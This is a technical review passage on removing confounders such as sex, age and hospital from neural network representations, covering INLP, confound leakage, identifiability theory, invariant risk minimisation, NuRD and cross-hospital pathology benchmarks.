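Suppose R consists of T, which is 1 for patients with the sign of disease and −1 for those without it, and S, a trace of sex. S is 3 for most women and −3 for most men. In the few other patients the trace is fainter. S is 1 for the women, who all have the sign, and −1 for the men, who all lack it. S alone identifies everyone's sex. But a probe that maximises the margin between the sexes, as logistic regression eventually does on such data, gives T and S equal weight, because T helps separate the patients whose S values are closest.

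INLP then deletes T + S and keeps T − S. If the final layer used only T, and so ignored sex, it now receives (T − S)/2 instead. This value is negative for every woman with a clear trace and positive for every man with one, so the layer classifies all these women as healthy and all these men as ill. The removal has made a fair classifier depend on sex. Another round of INLP deletes T − S as well, which leaves nothing to base a diagnosis on.

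Kumar and colleagues observed both failures in experiments. They started with classifiers that could not have learned the shortcut, because every training case had the same value of C. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every strength of association they tried, except when the label and confounder were unrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was an association.

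Stopping early does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial text, where they could add or remove the confounder. At the round where accuracy began to drop, a common signal to stop, adding or removing the confounder changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one setting, more than before any information was removed from the network. They held the final layer fixed in these experiments, so retraining it might have repaired some of the damage. The proof does not cover LEACE, which uses group means instead of a trained probe.

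### Removal that adds information

A correction can even make the confounder easier to read. Suppose someone flips a coin for each of the 1,200 patients in the worked example and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. By chance, 306 of the 600 women and 294 of the 600 men get heads. The coin predicts sex correctly 51% of the time. Regressing out sex subtracts each group's average, 0.51 for women and 0.49 for men:

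| Patients | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| Men | −0.49 | 0.51 |

Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe can't detect sex. But all four values are different, so a decision tree with three cut-offs can identify every patient's sex. The tree can therefore match the 83% accuracy of guessing from sex, even though its input is a coin flip, and it fails in the same way when the association reverses.

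Hamdan and colleagues (2023) called this confound leakage and warned that nonlinear classifiers can turn weak or nonexistent effects into nearly perfect predictions after such a correction. A rise in accuracy after confounder regression is therefore suspicious, and the corrected features need to be tested with a nonlinear probe before anyone trusts them.

He and colleagues measured a related effect on real chest X-rays when they tested orthogonalisation, a form of confounder regression that ignores the label. Among patients with the same label, a nonlinear classifier detected the chest tube better after orthogonalisation than without any correction, by 0.066 to 0.142 in AUROC across three networks. Orthogonalisation also subtracts the part of the group difference that comes from the diagnosis, which creates a new difference among patients with the same diagnosis.

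This kind of leakage can occur only if the correction uses each patient's recorded value of C. LEACE and TC-LEACE compute their output from R alone, so the output cannot contain more information about C than R does. MDN uses the recorded C, so it can leak even though its regression includes the label.

### Do the predictions still depend on it?

A confounder that can be read from the representation does no harm if the final layer doesn't use it. Parikh and colleagues therefore probed for sex in both the representation and the predicted risk of edema, which is the only output a doctor receives. Among patients with the same label, the strongest probe after ordinary training scored 0.98 on the representation but only 0.61 on the predicted risk. With the conditional version of fair normalizing flows at full strength, the scores were 0.59 and 0.51.

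Sheng and colleagues tracked the same distinction as they increased the amount that HyPA subtracts. Besides probing for the confounder, they measured how strongly it pulled on the prediction:

$$\left|\, w^\top \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C=0]\big) \right|$$

Here w is the difference between the output weights for the two labels, so the formula gives the gap between the groups' average scores. On the clinical notes about drug abuse and on hate speech, the probe stayed accurate while the pull fell at extreme settings, so HyPA seems to have blocked the confounder's effect without erasing the confounder information. On MIMIC, both fell, which suggests that HyPA did remove the information. Results on the other two datasets were in between. However, even a network that used only T would show a gap wherever the disease is more common in one group, so zero is the right target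 only on test data with α = 1.

Another common test is to delete the confounder and treat a drop in diagnostic accuracy as evidence that the network relied on it. This is unreliable, because in the experiments with INLP, accuracy also fell for classifiers that had never used the confounder. Some of the drops that Kim and colleagues measured after subtracting patient attributes could likewise have come from damage to signs of disease.

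Kumar and colleagues instead look at the cases that contradict the association, which are the ill men and healthy women in the worked example. Let A be the network's accuracy on these cases and A* the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the confounder. Their spuriousness score is

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

The rule that follows sex gets all the contradicting cases wrong and scores 1, while T gets 75% of them right and scores 0. A* is hard to find. Kumar and colleagues estimate it by training on cases with a single value of C. Trained only on women, the best classifier in the worked example would call everyone ill, because 5/6 of the women are ill. It would be right for half of the contradicting cases, so T would wrongly score 0.5. Balancing the numbers of ill and healthy women before training would avoid this.

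In shortcut testing, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how strongly a network encodes the confounder and measure how the performance gap between groups changes. They train many versions of the network with a second output that predicts an attribute such as age, and they strengthen, weaken or reverse the gradient from this output so that the versions encode age to different degrees. If the gap between age groups grows and shrinks with the encoding, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. Otherwise, the gap probably has another cause, and removing age is unlikely to close it. Brown and colleagues found some gaps of this second kind in medical images. The test requires training many networks. Reversing the gradient may also remove signs of disease, so the gap has to be interpreted together with the accuracy in each group.

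## When can the data tell task features from confounder features?

A removal method can pass all of these tests and still delete the wrong features. This can happen when the training data fit equally well whether a feature is a sign of the disease or a trace of the confounder. The separation of task features from confounder features is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. Adding patients cannot replace a missing assumption, because this definition already supposes that the distribution of the data is known exactly.

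### Perfect confounding

Suppose every ill patient in the training set is a woman and every healthy patient is a man, so that C always equals Y. Any feature that predicts the disease then predicts sex equally well. Every representation satisfies conditional independence, even one that consists only of sex, because there are no ill men or healthy women to compare. Marginal independence, R ⊥ C, now means the same as R ⊥ Y, so enforcing it removes everything that could help with the diagnosis.

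The data can tell task features from confounder features when there is overlap, meaning that every combination of label and confounder occurs. If most ill patients are women and most healthy patients are men, the ill men and healthy women show which features follow the disease rather than sex. With unlimited data, a tiny share of such patients would be enough.

Limited data may not be enough to tell task features from confounder features. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) generated points in the shape of a windmill. The label determined a point's blade, and the confounder determined its distance from the centre. The label and confounder were equal in 39,600 of the 40,000 training points. In the other 400 the confounder was random, so about 200 points broke the association. Ordinary training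 predicted the label with 99.97% accuracy where the association held, but only 58.56% where the confounder was random. Showing the network the 400 points as often as all the others combined changed these figures to 93.24% and 68.65%. The network still relied on distance, even though the blade identified the label perfectly, because the blades' curved edges are harder to learn.

Separate data on C can partly make up for a lack of overlap. A hospital whose scans come only from ill women and healthy men could obtain scans of healthy women from elsewhere and compare them with those of its healthy men to see which features differ. It would have to assume that sex affects scans of ill people in the same way, and that the two sets of scans don't differ for some other reason, such as the scanner used.

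### No labels at all

Some researchers have hoped to avoid labels by training a network to "disentangle" its input, so that each number in R corresponds to one underlying factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They showed that when at least two independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to recombine them so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, but the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

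The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ be the severity of a disease and z₂ the size of the head, both normally distributed with variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The new factors

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are again independent, but each mixes severity with head size. Both descriptions produce the same scans, so an algorithm that sees only scans cannot choose between them. Severity and head size are unrelated here, so the problem arises even without confounding.

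The theorem allows the scans to depend on the factors in any way. Real scans may have a structure that rules out most of the alternatives, but then the method has to assume the right structure. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. They found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

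### An auxiliary variable

One additional observed variable can make the factors identifiable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved this for a variable U, such as a time or a class label, under three main assumptions:

- The n factors are independent of each other once U is known, and each has a distribution from a standard family with k parameters that depend on U.
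- Different factors always give different images, apart from added noise.
- U takes at least nk + 1 values, and these change the parameters in sufficiently different ways.

Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to a linear mixture of simple functions of each one. Mild further conditions usually remove the mixing, so each recovered factor is a function, possibly nonlinear, of a single true factor. The data still don't determine the order of the factors.

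The rotation example shows why U helps. Suppose that at a second hospital severity has variance 4 and head size still has variance 1. The cloud there is an ellipse. After the 45-degree turn, the two new factors have a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent, which rules out the rotated description. But if the second hospital's patients differed only in having a higher average severity, the cloud would still be round and the rotation could not be detected. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception is unavoidable when the factors are normal and only their averages change.

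A yes-or-no confounder has only two values, so it meets the third condition only if nk = 1. Combining it with a yes-or-no diagnosis gives four values, but five normal factors whose means and variances both vary would need eleven. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Data from two hospitals were enough to rule out the rotation above, for example, although this isn't guaranteed with an arbitrary network. In simulations with five factors and 40 groups, the method recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three methods without U failed.

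The proof also has little bearing on a real training run. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee requires infinite data, a model that can represent any function, and an optimiser that finds the best solution. The recovered factors are also unlabelled, so someone still needs Y and C to tell which are signs of disease.

### Altered views of the same image

A computer can simulate scanner differences such as contrast, and a network can then learn to give the original and altered images the same representation, R. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the part that the alterations never change "content" and the rest "style". They prove that training can produce an R that contains all of the content and nothing else, although R may mix the individual content factors.

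The theorem allows content to influence style, which the independence assumption of Khemakhem and colleagues would usually exclude. But it requires that content and style be smooth functions of the image, that almost every combination of the two can occur (a form of overlap), that each style factor has some chance of changing, and that the size of the content block is known. If R depended on style anywhere, some alteration would change R, so R could not match perfectly between views. A second term in the objective spreads the representations as evenly as possible, which prevents the network from matching the views by discarding content.

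Style can still be predicted from R after content has been isolated. In a simulation where content influenced style, a regression on R explained 99% of the variation in content and 80% of the variation in style. When content and style were unrelated, it explained 7% or less of the variation in style. The remaining information about style is of the same kind as the information about sex in T, and removing it would be a mistake.

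Choosing the alterations is the difficult part. On rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, a representation trained by matching small crops of the same picture predicted the background colour perfectly, but predicted the kind of object no better than chance. With colour distortion added, it predicted the kind of object perfectly. This approach isn't available for many confounders. For example, no simple alteration changes the sex of the patient in a chest X-ray.

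### Invariant risk minimisation

Methods for invariant learning need data from several known environments instead of labels for C. As described earlier, they look for a representation whose relation to the label is the same in each one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a training objective, IRM. With L_e as the average loss in environment e, the final layer w must be the best one for R in every environment separately:

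$$\min_{R,\,w}\ \sum_e L_e(w \circ R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} L_e(w' \circ R) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Each constraint is a training problem of its own, so in practice they use a penalty. If f is the network's output before it is converted into a probability, training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

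The penalty is positive if scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that the constraint adds nothing to ordinary training when there is only one environment.

If half the patients are ill at each of two hospitals like the one in the worked example, with α = 5 and α = 2, a woman's risk of illness is 83% at the first and 67% at the second, so IRM rejects sex. The risk for a patient with the sign T is 75% at both, so IRM keeps T. But if only a fifth of the patients at a third hospital are ill, the risk with T is 43% there, and IRM would reject T as well. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumption that rules out this case, which is that the environment has no direct effect on the label. This assumption is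 doubtful for hospitals, because some treat far sicker patients than others. Requiring R to be independent of the hospital given the diagnosis would keep T.

### How many environments does IRM need?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed for a simple model that invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best stable predictor only if there are more environments than confounder features. In this model, P(Y) is fixed, and each feature is normally distributed around an average that depends on the label. These averages are the same in every environment for stable features but vary between environments for confounder features. The input is a linear mixture of all the features, and the data are unlimited.

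Suppose that a scanner leaves two traces with equal noise. At one hospital, the traces differ between ill and healthy patients by 2 and 1 on average, and at another by 1 and 2. Neither trace has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum differs by 3 at both hospitals, so the same final layer is best at both and the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. At a third hospital where the differences are 1 and 1, the sum would differ by only 2 and would no longer satisfy it. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy. The unknowns are the weights of the d_e features, so such a combination exists until there are more equations than weights. Using it also lowers the training loss, so IRM selects it over the right answer.

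For a representation with a hundred confounder features, the guarantee would therefore require more than a hundred hospitals. It no longer holds when the input depends nonlinearly on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on images resembling the training data and uses the confounder everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero. At a sufficiently different hospital, it behaves like a network with ordinary training, and it can be wrong almost every time if the associations reverse there. The proof doesn't show that training will find this predictor, but it would be nearly indistinguishable from the right one on the training data.

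### Nuisance-randomised distillation

A single environment can be enough if the confounder is recorded. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, assume that only P(C | Y) changes between populations. P(Y) and P(X | Y, C) stay the same, and every value of C can occur with every label. Their method, NuRD, has two steps:

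1. Weight each training case by P(Y)/P(Y | C), which makes the label and the confounder independent. In the worked example, each ill woman counts as 0.6 of a patient and each healthy woman as 3, so both groups count as 300.
2. Train R to predict Y on the weighted data, with a penalty on the mutual information between C and the pair (Y, R).

The second step deals with features that mix the disease and the confounder. Suppose the image provides two features, X₁ = Y − C plus a lot of noise and X₂ = Y + C plus very little noise. After weighting, C alone doesn't predict the label, but X₂ still does, so a network trained only on the weighted data will rely mainly on X₂. If C later becomes strongly associated with the opposite label, X₂ tends to indicate the wrong label. The sum X₁ + X₂ avoids this problem because C cancels out. In a simulation of this kind, accuracy after the association reversed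 was 39% with ordinary training and 58% with NuRD, while the best linear predictor free of C reached 62%.

Puli and colleagues prove that if, in the weighted data, C adds no information about Y once R is known, then a predictor based on R does at least as well as one that ignores the image in every population their assumptions allow. Among the representations R that meet this condition, the one most informative about Y performs best in all of those populations. This guarantee is stronger than IRM's, but it depends on knowing C.

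One test of NuRD used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients' X-rays came from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients' came from another. The test set reversed these proportions. The four-pixel border of each image served as the confounder, since it shows traces of the hospital but no lung. Accuracy was 37% with ordinary training and 61% with NuRD, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of NuRD that generated new images instead of weighting the old ones reached 41%. The experiment shows that a rough stand-in for the confounder can help, but it does not measure performance at a new hospital, because both collections supplied training images. One drawback of using borders is that no two are identical, so nobody can check overlap by counting cases.

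### When one feature carries both

Brain shrinkage increases with dementia and also with age. Suppose it is the only feature, and that it equals Y + C, where C is 1 for an old patient and 0 for a young one:

| | Healthy | Dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | 1 |
| Old | 1 | 2 |

Conditional independence leaves no information in R here. R must be the same for shrinkage values 1 and 2 among patients with dementia, and for 0 and 1 among healthy people, so it is the same for everyone. If the four groups are equally large, a diagnosis based on R is 50% accurate. Diagnosing dementia in anyone with shrinkage would be right for 75% of people, but it would misdiagnose every healthy old person.

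The distribution is known exactly in this example, so better data of the same kind could not help. The theorems above all assume that the image determines the underlying factors, which fails here because a value of 1 could mean either dementia or old age.

One remedy is to give the network the patient's age instead of hiding it. Subtracting C from the shrinkage then gives the right diagnosis every time. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that if C is available for new patients, a predictor trained on the weighted data with both X and C is the best choice under their assumptions. Almost every medical record includes age, so removing it from the representation may often be the wrong approach. A second measurement can also separate age from dementia if they affect it in different proportions than the first. If another brain region shrank with age but not with dementia, the difference between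 the regions would isolate the disease, much as the sum X₁ + X₂ did.

### Errors in the confounder, and confounders nobody recorded

Now suppose the records in the worked example give the wrong value of C for a random 10% of patients. Weighting makes the recorded value independent of the diagnosis, but the true α falls only from 5 to 2.0, not to 1. A regression layer such as MDN underestimates the effect of C, so it subtracts too little and leaves half of the true difference between the groups' averages within each label.

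Despite such errors, features that are exactly independent of the recorded confounder within each label are also independent of the true one, because each recorded group mixes the same two true groups in different proportions. But the difference in averages between the recorded groups would be only 62% of the true difference, so a penalty or a probe could easily miss a small one. If the errors depend on the image, for instance because people overlook faint chest drains, features that are exactly independent of the recorded confounder may still depend on the true one.

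The penalty has no effect on an unrecorded confounder. Data from several environments can reveal the confounder, but only if its relation to the label varies between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* considers a model in which environments differ only in the averages of the spurious features. It proves that if those averages are the same everywhere, no sample size is large enough to tell the spurious features from the task features. For example, if every hospital in the training set sends its sickest patients to the same type of scanner, comparing the hospitals won't reveal that the scanner is a confounder.

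### What recent theory has relaxed

Theorists have reduced the number of environments needed mainly by placing stricter conditions on each one. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments can be enough if every source of noise in the system shifts in them. Violations of this condition can be detected in the data, but the detection method uses measurements of the causal variables themselves, and a network that reads scans receives only pixels.

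Small examples in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) show that too few environments can leave more than one invariant set of features. With two features and two environments, two sets were invariant, and the method split the posterior probability between them. Adding a third environment left only one invariant set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions that guarantee a single answer: leaving out a real predictor must break the invariance, adding a spurious one must also break it, and spurious predictors must not be able to compensate exactly for missing real ones. The scanner traces whose sum looked stable show how a special combination can violate such conditions.

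Even a successful search for invariance may miss the signs of disease that a doctor wants to find. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that any set of variables containing all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects is invariant, so the causes are at best the smallest such set. In a scan, the signs of disease are effects of Y. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) addresses this case by requiring R to be independent of the environment given the label. The method doesn't need a full causal diagram, and it allows environments to influence the variables without fully determining them, but it assumes that the label causes the features.

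In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to drop that assumption too. They consider three causal structures with unobserved confounders, each requiring a different condition on the representation R: R ⊥ E | Y, Y ⊥ E | R, or R ⊥ E, where E is the environment. Enforcing the wrong condition discards useful information. Their method measures how badly a predictive representation violates each condition and gives most weight to the one the representation can satisfy. This works only if one of the three structures is correct and the environments differ in P(X), in P(X | Y) and in P(Y | X). A hospital that does not know the causal direction therefore needs more varied data.

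The table lists what each family of methods has to assume and whether anyone can test it.

| Method family | Main assumption | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence (adversaries, penalties, erasure within labels) | Overlap; the disease shapes the image | Overlap yes, by counting; the direction of cause usually not |
| Regression layers | C shifts each feature by the same amount in ill and healthy patients | Yes, by comparing the shift within each label |
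| Weighting with an independence penalty (NuRD) | Overlap; P(Y) and P(X given Y and C) stay the same in new populations | Overlap yes, if C has few values; the rest only with labelled data from the new population |
| Editing weights | The task and the confounder depend on separable weights | Partly, by comparing the edit with random edits of the same size |
| Disentanglement without labels | The method's built-in structure matches the true factors | No |
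| Auxiliary variable | Factors independent given U; enough different values of U | The number of values yes; the independence not directly, because the factors are hidden |
| Altered views | Alterations change every trace of C and no sign of disease | Partly, with cases labelled for Y and C |
| Invariant risk minimisation | More environments than confounder features; a stable relation between R and Y | Stability only across the training environments; the number of confounder features no |
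| Groups inferred from a network's errors | Ordinary training relies on the confounder, not the disease | No, without outside information |

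## Does removal help on scanners and hospitals not seen in training?

Most of the tests described so far used the same hospitals or scanners for training and testing, and changed only how often the disease occurred at each. NuRD's pneumonia test, for example, mixed two X-ray collections in opposite proportions. In practice, a network often has to work at a hospital that supplied none of its training images. If the confounder C is the hospital, C then takes a value that did not appear in training.

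### Why invariance may not extend to a new hospital

If a removal method achieves conditional independence across three training hospitals, P(R | Y, C) is the same at all three. It may still differ at a fourth, because no training image shows how the fourth hospital's equipment affects a scan.

Removal can even make a network worse on scanners and hospitals not seen in training. Suppose a network has two features for detecting tumours, A and B, and each is normally 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. A depends on colour, and differences in staining between the three training hospitals shift it by up to 0.2 in either direction. B depends on fine texture, which looks the same at all three. Ordinary training might produce a rule that averages A and B and classifies anything above 0.5 as a tumour. A removal method has to drop A, because its distribution differs between hospitals, and use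 B alone. Both rules classify all the training data correctly.

At a new hospital with a blurry scanner that lowers B by 0.6, tumours score 0.4 on B, so the network that uses only B misses all of them. The ordinary network still finds them because the average of A and B is 0.7. At another new hospital, an unusual stain raises A by 1.2. The average for healthy tissue there is 0.6, so the ordinary network classifies all of it as tumour, while the network that uses only B is always right. Removal helps if the new hospital differs from the training hospitals in the way they differ from each other, but we cannot tell from the training data whether it will.

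### Tumour detection at a fifth hospital

CAMELYON17, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), tests this with the task of detecting breast cancer that has spread, using microscope images of lymph nodes. The data are about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training images, the fourth supplies images for choosing settings, and the fifth, whose images look the most distinctive, supplies the final test set. Half of the patches in each of these three sets show a tumour, so a change in prevalence cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

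The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. CORAL penalises differences in the means and covariances of R between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss.

| Method | Training hospitals, new patches | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
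| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |

All three alternatives did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital but worse at the fifth. Someone choosing by accuracy at the fourth hospital could have picked CORAL, which did worst at the fifth.

The standard deviation between runs at the fifth hospital was 6 to 8 points, so only CORAL's deficit is clearly larger than chance would produce. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) used the same models and training algorithms but got the opposite order, with 72.4% for CORAL, 70.9% for IRM and 66.7% for ordinary training. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) lists 71.5% for V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between hospitals, but this is too close to 70.3% to count as a gain. The benchmark therefore gives no good reason to expect these penalties to help, or to expect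 any particular one to do harm.

Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, made a bigger difference. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), augmentation raised the accuracy of ordinary training at the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. CORAL and the adversarial method DANN were less accurate than ordinary training with augmentation, even though they could also use unlabelled images from the fifth hospital. Augmentation can introduce variation that the training hospitals lack. In the example above, blurring some training images would have trained the network not to rely on B alone.

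Networks trained in the ordinary way can still be much less accurate at hospitals not seen in training. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated ordinary training and chose the final network without using data from either held-out hospital. Accuracy was 96.6% at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

### Photographs, sketches and camera traces

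Results for general images are similar. DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, holds out one kind of image at a time for testing, such as sketches when the training set contains photographs, paintings and cartoons. Ordinary training was hard to beat when every method received the same amount of tuning. A year later, Sagawa and colleagues tested a wider range of data, including satellite images, text and molecules, and found that many methods did no better than ordinary training even with extra unlabelled data. The clear successes relied heavily on data augmentation.

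More recent work has found gains, though against weaker baselines. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that people cannot see, such as those from JPEG compression, resizing or a particular camera. These traces are associated with content, since people photograph football with longer lenses than plots of land. To test whether networks exploit this association, the researchers gave each category of training image its own JPEG setting and varied how many images followed the rule. As the association grew stronger, a probe could read the JPEG setting from R more accurately. When the association was strong, the network also classified ordinary test images less accurately.

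They then tried to remove the traces from trained encoders by adding one linear layer. They trained this layer against a linear classifier that predicts the JPEG setting, using a loss much like Dinsdale and colleagues' confusion loss. Other loss terms keep the output close to the original representation and push apart the representations of images with the same JPEG setting.

The layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type, although its training used only JPEG labels. Removing one known confounder can therefore sometimes protect against others that nobody labelled. It probably did so here because JPEG compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine, pixel-level patterns. Scanner blur and unusual staining have less in common, so removing one may not protect against the other.

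Stojnić and colleagues tested the modified encoders on corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and sketches. Accuracy often rose, with the largest gains for encoders that had been most sensitive to the traces, such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. It sometimes fell for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2. They compared the modified encoders with the unmodified ones, not with equally tuned alternatives, and none of the three test sets isolates the effect of a new camera.

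Augmenting the training images with colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale also raised a standard network's accuracy, from 34.5% to 37.7% on renderings and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of this gain may be unrelated to camera traces, since a network trained partly on grey images should classify sketches more accurately.

### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Many pathology laboratories now start from a foundation model, a large encoder trained on huge numbers of tissue images from many hospitals. One might hope that such varied training would make the hospital irrelevant. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations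 and computed

$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts summed over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest of the scores they quote was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A linear classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's representations 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

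*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) shows that this affects comparisons between hospitals. Pathology models had to decide which of two tissue images was more like a third. They were right 63 to 69% of the time when all three images came from one institution, but only 18 to 44% when the correct match came from another. This is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the models favored the image from the same institution.

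Standardising the colours of slides, known as stain normalisation, does not solve the problem. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that traces of the hospital remained in the representations after stain normalisation. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 models combined stain normalisation with a correction of the representations, but accuracy still dropped across centres.

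Adversarial training appears to do better, but the evidence comes from hospitals seen in training. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable network with gradient reversal to eleven frozen encoders, using breast cancer patches from four hospitals. With the encoder UNI2-h, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy on the type of cancer stayed at 0.92. All four hospitals appeared in both the training and test data, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital. Zhang also does not describe training a new probe after removal, and an adversary's failure to identify the hospital is weak evidence that the information is gone.

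Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained the encoders themselves. They scored ten models on PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres and uses a later version of the robustness index, with 1 as the best score. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after fine-tuning. On data from five hospitals not used in the fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 improved from 0.02 to 0.70, so the invariance it gained extended to unseen hospitals, but the older Phikon improved only from 0.01 to 0.24.

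A better index does not guarantee more accurate diagnosis. In Filiot and colleagues' tests, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose modestly, from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every model it tested, but on one of the datasets a patch's nearest neighbours became slightly less likely to share its class. Neither result measures how well a classifier trained at some hospitals performs at another.

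### Alignment with whole hospitals held out

Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tuned two foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, to distinguish two types of lung cancer. They used an MMD penalty that aligns the hospitals' feature distributions within each label. They trained on four of six hospitals and tested on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible splits. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

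| Training | UNI | CONCH-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, trained at the test hospital | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Linear classifier, trained at four other hospitals | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| The same, with Reinhard stain normalisation | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| The same, with Macenko stain normalisation | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Fine-tuning with alignment within labels | 83.8 | 82.5 |

Alignment raised accuracy by about two points, while stain normalisation lowered it. This is some of the best evidence that removal can help at a new hospital, but it does not show how much of the gain came from removal, because the ordinary classifier used a frozen encoder and the aligned version could also change the encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder without the penalty would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of fine-tuning. When Vardi and colleagues kept UNI frozen and trained an extra layer with the penalty, accuracy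 was 82.5%, a gain less than half as large as that of the full method.

Removal also had little room to improve performance. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* measures how much of the gap between hospitals a better encoder closes by itself. With UNI and four training hospitals, a plain linear classifier came within 1.4 points of one trained at the test hospital, compared with a gap of 3.9 points when it was trained on a single hospital.

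The gains were larger when the method could use unlabelled images from the new hospital. With labelled images from only one hospital, accuracy on two cancer tasks rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points, and by 2.8 to 9.8 points on images from the new hospital that were not used for adaptation. Because the new hospital's images have no labels, the method aligns them using the classifier's own predictions, which works less well when prevalence differs between hospitals. When 70% of the new hospital's images belonged to one class, the gains shrank to between 1.7 and 6.2 points.

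### ComBat and the missing estimate

ComBat, a statistical correction that began in genetics, is a common way to harmonise data from different hospitals. It models feature j of patient i at hospital s as

$$R_{ij} = a_j + b_j z_i + \gamma_{sj} + \delta_{sj}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where z stands for characteristics whose effects it should preserve, such as age or diagnosis, and ε is what remains. The hospital shifts the feature by γ and stretches its spread by δ. ComBat estimates both, pooling information across features so that the estimates are less erratic in small samples, then subtracts γ and divides the remainder by δ. It therefore goes further than the regression layer MDN, which corrects only the shift.

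Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, applied ComBat to six pathology foundation models, using four datasets with two hospitals each and two ways of combining patches into a diagnosis for the whole slide. The association between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to perfect in the training data, while the test data had none. Averaged over the levels of association, ComBat lowered balanced accuracy in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.6 points. Accuracy rose in most combinations on one breast cancer dataset, by up to 7.8 points, and fell in nearly all combinations on another, by up to 8.5.

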